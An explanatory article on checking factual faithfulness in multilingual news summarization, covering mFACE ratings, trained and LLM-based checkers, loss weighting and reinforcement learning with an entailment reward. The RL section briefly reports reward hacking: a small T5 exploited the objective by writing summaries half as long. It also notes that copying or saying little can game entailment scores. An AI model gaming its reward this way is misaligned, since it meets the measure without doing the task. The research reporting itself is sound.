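The paper's appendix includes a few articles with the models' summaries. For a French article about an Ebola vaccine, the Vanilla model's summary described the Oxford trials as large-scale, although they involved 72 volunteers. The Filtered model's summary stated that Oxford scientists had launched trials of an experimental vaccine, a claim the article supports.

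Another French article, about cholera in Algeria, is less straightforward. It says the previous count, released on Friday, was 41 confirmed cases, including one death, and 88 suspected cases. On Saturday the health ministry announced a second death, in the province of Blida. It also reported a confirmed case in Médéa and a suspected one in Aïn Defla, two provinces the outbreak had not reached before.

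The reference summary gives 46 confirmed cases among 139 people hospitalized since 7 August 2018, but none of those details is in the article. They are presumably the ministry's latest figures, which the journalist gave in the opening paragraph and did not need to repeat, but a rater following the instructions has to answer no.

According to the Vanilla summary, the ministry announced on Saturday that there had been several deaths and that suspected cases had reached 100. The article mentions two deaths, so "several" is an overstatement, and the figure of 100 has no basis in the article.

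According to the Controlled summary, the ministry confirmed on Saturday that the number of cases had risen and that two people had died. To verify this, a reader has to combine sentences from the article, adding the second death to the one in Friday's count and inferring the rise from the new case in Médéa. This is the only one of the four summaries that the article supports.

According to the Filtered summary, the ministry announced 41 confirmed and 88 suspected cases on Saturday. Both numbers are in the article, but they are from Friday's count. The summary also leaves out the second death, which was the news. Aharoni and colleagues call this summary correct, but it fails their own attribution rule because the article does not say that the ministry announced those figures on Saturday. The mistake is easy for both a person and a checker to miss because every name, number and day in the sentence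 comes from the article.

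## What the ratings and the idea led to: better checkers and other training methods (2023 to 2026)

mFACE's checker learned from NLI examples, none of which was a summary of a news article. The human ratings made it possible to train on the task itself. Aharoni and colleagues fine-tuned three more copies of mT5-XXL on their 31,499 rated summaries, one each for quality, attribution and informativeness, and held back 10% of the ratings for testing. The table gives each score's correlation with the average human rating.

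| Score | Quality | Attribution | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| NLI checker | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Model trained on quality ratings | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Model trained on attribution ratings | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Model trained on informativeness ratings | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The attribution model's scores correlated better with the ratings than the NLI checker's did (0.57 to 0.36), but this may be partly because it learned patterns in how the raters scored. Its test summaries came from the same systems and languages as its training summaries. The raters' strictness varied by language, so a model could raise its correlation just by giving every Japanese summary a low score.

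In the paper's abstract, Aharoni and colleagues announce the release of the models and ratings, and a footnote links to a folder in Google Research's code repository. In another footnote, they write that the release is still to come. Neither footnote gives a date. The Google researchers behind *SEAHORSE* (2023), a larger collection of rated summaries, got the mFACE ratings by contacting Aharoni and colleagues. Elizabeth Clark, the contact author for *SEAHORSE*, was also an author of mFACE.

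### Better checkers, tested on the mFACE ratings

Human ratings are expensive, so in *TrueTeacher* Zorik Gekhman, Aharoni and three colleagues used a large language model to label summaries instead. They trained mT5-XXL on XL-Sum, then used it to summarize how-to guides in English, French, Spanish and German. FLAN-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, labelled each summary as supported or unsupported by its guide. The researchers added 100,000 of these labelled summaries to the NLI data that mFACE's checker had used.

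On 3,150 of the mFACE ratings, the average ROC AUC per language rose from 73.3 to 77.2, and 35 of the 45 sets improved. Each set has only about 70 ratings, so the result for any one language is uncertain, but 35 improvements out of 45 would rarely happen by chance. XL-Sum has no German, so the new data covered only three of the 45 sets, and at least 32 of the improvements were in languages it did not cover.

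A version trained on 100,000 English summaries alone reached 75.7 and improved results on 32 sets. More than half of the gain therefore required no new text in other languages, which suggests that the original checker had too little training on summaries as well as on other languages.

Experiments in English help explain the gain. Earlier methods made inconsistent examples by editing human-written summaries, for instance by swapping one name for another. Such edits don't always create an error, and the errors they do create can differ from those a real summarizer makes. When Gekhman and colleagues relabelled one earlier method's edited summaries with FLAN-PaLM, the average ROC AUC on TRUE rose from 80.8 to 85.3. Summaries from real summarizers gave 85.5 with labels about as noisy as the earlier method's, and 86.4 with FLAN-PaLM's labels.

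*SEAHORSE* used human raters, who answered six yes-or-no questions about each of 96,645 summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. One question was about attribution, defined as in mFACE. The researchers fine-tuned mT5-XXL on the answers and tested it on the mFACE ratings without further training. They compared it with two other mT5-XXL models, one trained on XNLI and one trained on the mFACE ratings.

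| Checker | Correlation, five shared languages | ROC AUC, five shared languages | Correlation, all mFACE languages | ROC AUC, all mFACE languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on XNLI | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Trained on *SEAHORSE* | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Trained on mFACE ratings | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.82 |

On the five shared languages, all of which XNLI covers, neither of the first two checkers is clearly better, since each does better on one measure. When the other 40 sets are included, the XNLI model drops from 0.82 to 0.74, while the model trained on *SEAHORSE* holds steady. The number of training languages can't explain this difference, because XNLI covers 13 of the 45 sets and *SEAHORSE* only five. As with the English-only version of *TrueTeacher*, practice in judging whole summaries against whole documents seems to be what carries over to new languages.

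Familiar material may also have helped, because some of the *SEAHORSE* training summaries were of XL-Sum articles. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the same checker also did well on English CNN summaries, a source it had not trained on. Its ROC AUC there was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for an English entailment model.

Even the best of these correlations is moderate, partly because the labels are noisy. When two *SEAHORSE* raters judged the same summary, they gave the same answer about attribution 73% of the time.

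The *SEAHORSE* team also argued against training checkers on ratings like mFACE's, which are all for summaries of test articles. Developers use automatic checkers to choose settings and checkpoints when building a summarizer. If a checker is trained on ratings of test-article summaries, these choices can favour a system that suits those articles, and the system's test score will overstate how well it handles new ones. The team therefore took its own training summaries from the datasets' validation articles.

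### Translated training data and weighted examples

In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multilingual Summarisation*, Qiu, Ziser and colleagues (2023) built a multilingual checker, mFACT, in a different way. They scored English BBC summaries with four existing English checkers, two for distortions and two for additions, and averaged the results. They labelled the highest-ranked article-summary pairs faithful and the lowest-ranked hallucinated, and machine-translated both groups into Chinese, Spanish, French, Hindi, Turkish and Vietnamese. Then they trained a classifier based on multilingual BERT, an older and much smaller model than mT5-XXL, to tell the two groups apart.

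On held-out translated pairs, mFACT was right 95.3% of the time. The same BERT model trained on XNLI instead scored 52.9%, little better than guessing, because it recognized only 8.4% of the faithful pairs. This result is weak evidence against mFACE's entailment approach, because the XNLI baseline was far smaller than mFACE's checker and the test labels came from the same four English checkers that had labelled mFACT's training data. The test also left out the middling cases, which are the hardest to judge.

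A comparison with human preferences is fairer. mFACT's scores had a correlation of 0.45 with those preferences, compared with 0.22 for the XNLI baseline. But the study covered only nine documents in each of six languages, so the difference could be due to chance.

Qiu and colleagues also changed how the summarizer uses the scores. Instead of mFACE's yes-or-no cut-off, they used loss weighting, which keeps every example but lets the less faithful ones teach the model less. For a batch of *m* examples, the model's parameters *θ* change as follows:

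*θ*′ = *θ* − *η* · (1/*m*) · Σᵢ *z*ᵢ ∇*J*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ; *θ*)

Here *J* is the usual training loss for document *x*ᵢ and reference summary *y*ᵢ, ∇*J* is its gradient (how the loss changes with each parameter), and *η* is the learning rate. The new term is *z*ᵢ, the faithfulness score. An example that scores 0.2 changes the parameters a fifth as much as it would in ordinary training. If every *z*ᵢ were either 0 or 1, the method would amount to filtering.

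They tested it on summarizers that had learned the task only in English and then had to summarize in the six other languages. Compared with ordinary training, weighting raised the average mFACT score from 33.1 to 34.3 and the ROUGE score for single words from 24.8 to 25.4. They also measured copying, which mFACE had not done. Weighting reduced it, with the share of word pairs in the summaries that did not appear in the article rising from 26% to 35%.

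In the human evaluation, three native speakers compared the two systems' summaries of the nine documents per language. They preferred the weighted model for both faithfulness and informativeness in all six languages, although agreement between raters was only fair (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.28, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). In French, they preferred it even though its mFACT score had fallen from 38.7 to 36.8. Qiu and colleagues argued that filtering can damage summary quality, but they didn't include a filtered model in the comparison, so it is unclear whether weighting is better than filtering.

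### Entailment as a reward

Filtering, control markers and loss weighting all train a summarizer on human-written references. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), Roit, Ferret and colleagues, again including Aharoni, instead trained the summarizer by scoring its own summaries. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to make outputs that receive a high score, called a reward, more likely. Here the reward came from the English entailment model that had done well in TRUE.

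A model that cares only about entailment can succeed by copying sentences or by saying almost nothing. Human raters reward copying too. Among the nine sources in *SEAHORSE*, the one with the highest attribution was a PaLM model that had seen a single example of the task, and in 14% of its summaries the first fifth exactly matched the opening of the article. Roit and colleagues therefore started from a trained summarizer and penalized the new model for drifting away from it. The reward for each token *y* was

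*r* = (1 − *α*) · *r*_NLI + *α* · log(*p*_old(*y*) / *p*_new(*y*))

The first part, *r*_NLI, is zero until the summary ends, when it becomes the logarithm of the entailment probability. The second part compares the probabilities that the original and new summarizers give to the token. If the new model gives the token a higher probability than the original does, this part is negative and lowers the reward. A larger *α* keeps the new model closer to the original.

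They trained versions with *α* at 0.1 (weak penalty) and 0.2 (strong penalty) on XSum, the English BBC dataset, and compared them with both of mFACE's methods. Three people rated each summary for 100 test articles, except the summaries from the model with control markers. Salience means the summary covers the important points.

| Model | NLI score | ROUGE-1 | Summary words found in article | Length (tokens) | Attribution | Salience |
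|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.9 | 45.3 | 68.9% | 21.7 | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Filtering | 74.5 | 43.8 | 69.2% | 20.7 | 31.3% | 61.3% |
| Control markers | 71.6 | 45.2 | 69.8% | 20.9 | – | – |
| Reward, strong penalty | 83.2 | 44.8 | 72.1% | 20.1 | 39.0% | 70.6% |
| Reward, weak penalty | 94.7 | 41.8 | 75.0% | 17.7 | 56.6% | 78.0% |

The weak-penalty model more than doubled the attribution of ordinary training, while filtering added four points, within the margin of error. The reward model's NLI score of 94.7 is far too high as an absolute figure, since the raters' figure was 56.6%. But its gain over ordinary training was real, because attribution rose by 29 points, nearly as much as the NLI score's 31.

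The main measured drawback was lost detail. The weak-penalty model's summaries were 18% shorter. Roit and colleagues also examined 60 cases in which the strong-penalty model's summary had changed enough during training to reverse the entailment verdict. In 27 of them, the model had left something out, such as a place or a time. In 13, it had made a detail vaguer, so that astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth". Copying increased only modestly, and the copied stretches stayed short. Raters found the summaries more salient than before, so the omissions did not seem to remove the main point.

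The results depended on model size, however. When the researchers applied the strong-penalty settings to a T5 with 220 million parameters, it learned to exploit the training objective by writing summaries half as long as the references.

The reward can't correct errors that the checker misses. Raters rejected 39 of the weak-penalty model's 100 summaries, and in 28 of those the fault was a small addition such as a name, a number or a job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador when the article gave no job for him. The checker had accepted most of these summaries. A checker may miss such a detail when it matches something the model learned in training. All the experiments were in English, so they don't show whether the reward would work with a weaker checker in a language such as Kyrgyz.

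### Language models as judges

A general language model can also judge a summary directly, from written instructions or after a little training. An early multilingual comparison with entailment models came from question answering. For *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023), Muller, Wieting and colleagues, again including Aharoni, collected about 10,000 human judgements of whether a passage supported an answer in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian or Telugu. PaLM 2, a Google language model fine-tuned on 250 of these judgements, outperformed entailment models trained on millions of examples. But checking a short answer against a passage is easier than checking a summary against a full article.

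Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, tested judges on summaries and on answers drawn from retrieved documents, in seven languages. They used the mFACE ratings only for Arabic, but this shows that at least some of the data had reached researchers outside Google. Their method has a small language model create its own training data. The model summarizes an article, then writes a corrupted version of the article and summarizes that, so the first summary should be faithful to the original and the second should not. It then judges each sentence and explains its judgement, and the researchers fine-tune it on the judgements that match the expected answers.

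They compared the results with a prompted model about eight times larger and with MiniCheck, a specialized checker trained only on English. The scores are balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

| Judge | Average of eight tests | mFACE ratings in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 76.1 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, prompted | 65.1 | 64.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, self-trained | 77.4 | 72.7 |
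| Gemma 2, 9 billion, prompted | 75.6 | 72.8 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion, self-trained | 78.5 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion, prompted | 80.0 | 76.7 |

At similar sizes, a specialized checker trained on English did as well as or better than a prompted general model, even in other languages. After self-training, the general models did better on average, but not on the mFACE ratings, where MiniCheck stayed slightly ahead of both small judges and only the largest model beat it. The comparison leaves out the multilingual checkers from 2023, so it doesn't show whether judges of this kind are now better than those checkers.

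Alfano and colleagues got their best results by training on English alone, whereas *TrueTeacher* did better with four languages. Label quality probably explains the difference. FLAN-PaLM was a very large teacher model used in its strongest languages, while a small model that generates its own examples in Hindi will produce worse ones. Alfano and colleagues found that training in the test language was associated with better results only where the starting model already scored above 65% on a general knowledge test in that language. Adding XNLI examples did not help, and in two of three experiments it made the judge worse.

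Two other studies from 2025 show that language models do worse as judges outside English or do worse than trained metrics. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people check summaries of 150 documents in English and Chinese, from news and medical papers to meetings. They measured how well four language models' faithfulness scores matched the human ones. The correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.67 in English and from 0.41 to 0.59 in Chinese, and every model did worse in Chinese. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was the best in both languages, ahead of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

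*Beyond N-Grams* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) covered eight languages, including Yoruba, Hebrew and Turkish. Gemini 1.0 Pro's ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.08 to 0.19, depending on the criterion and on how well resourced the languages were. COMET, a smaller model trained to evaluate translations, reached 0.13 to 0.32. However, the criteria were coherence and completeness, not faithfulness, and Gemini 1.0 was already old by 2025.

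### How faithful newer summarizers are

Min and colleagues also measured how faithful the summarizers were, using new human labels instead of mFACE's. Six large language models from 2024 scored between 83.5% and 89.4% in English and between 77.1% and 82.7% in Chinese, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet highest in both. Each model scored 6 to 8 points lower in Chinese, but the Chinese documents were machine translations of the English ones, which may account for some of the drop.

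These figures come from an easier test than the 52% attribution of mFACE's best system. They count faithful sentences, while mFACE's raters rejected a whole summary for one unsupported detail. If 87% of sentences are faithful and errors fall independently, only about 66% of three-sentence summaries have no errors. The documents and raters also differ, so the comparison supports only a general impression of progress. The models tested are well behind those in use in late 2026.

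The newer evidence on languages with little data is less informative about faithfulness. In *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages*, Palen-Michel and Lignos (2025) used XL-Sum and a similar news dataset but not the mFACE ratings. They found that a small mT5 fine-tuned on many languages at once beat prompted language models on most measures. In Khmer, for example, it scored 38.2 on ROUGE-1, compared with 15.6 for Aya-101, a multilingual model with about 13 billion parameters. Two of the smaller language models often answered in English when the article was in Amharic, Georgian, Khmer, Lao or Burmese.

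But ROUGE measures how closely a system's summaries resemble the reference summaries, not whether they keep to the article. Palen-Michel and Lignos also tried using a language model as a judge and concluded that such judges may be less reliable in these languages.
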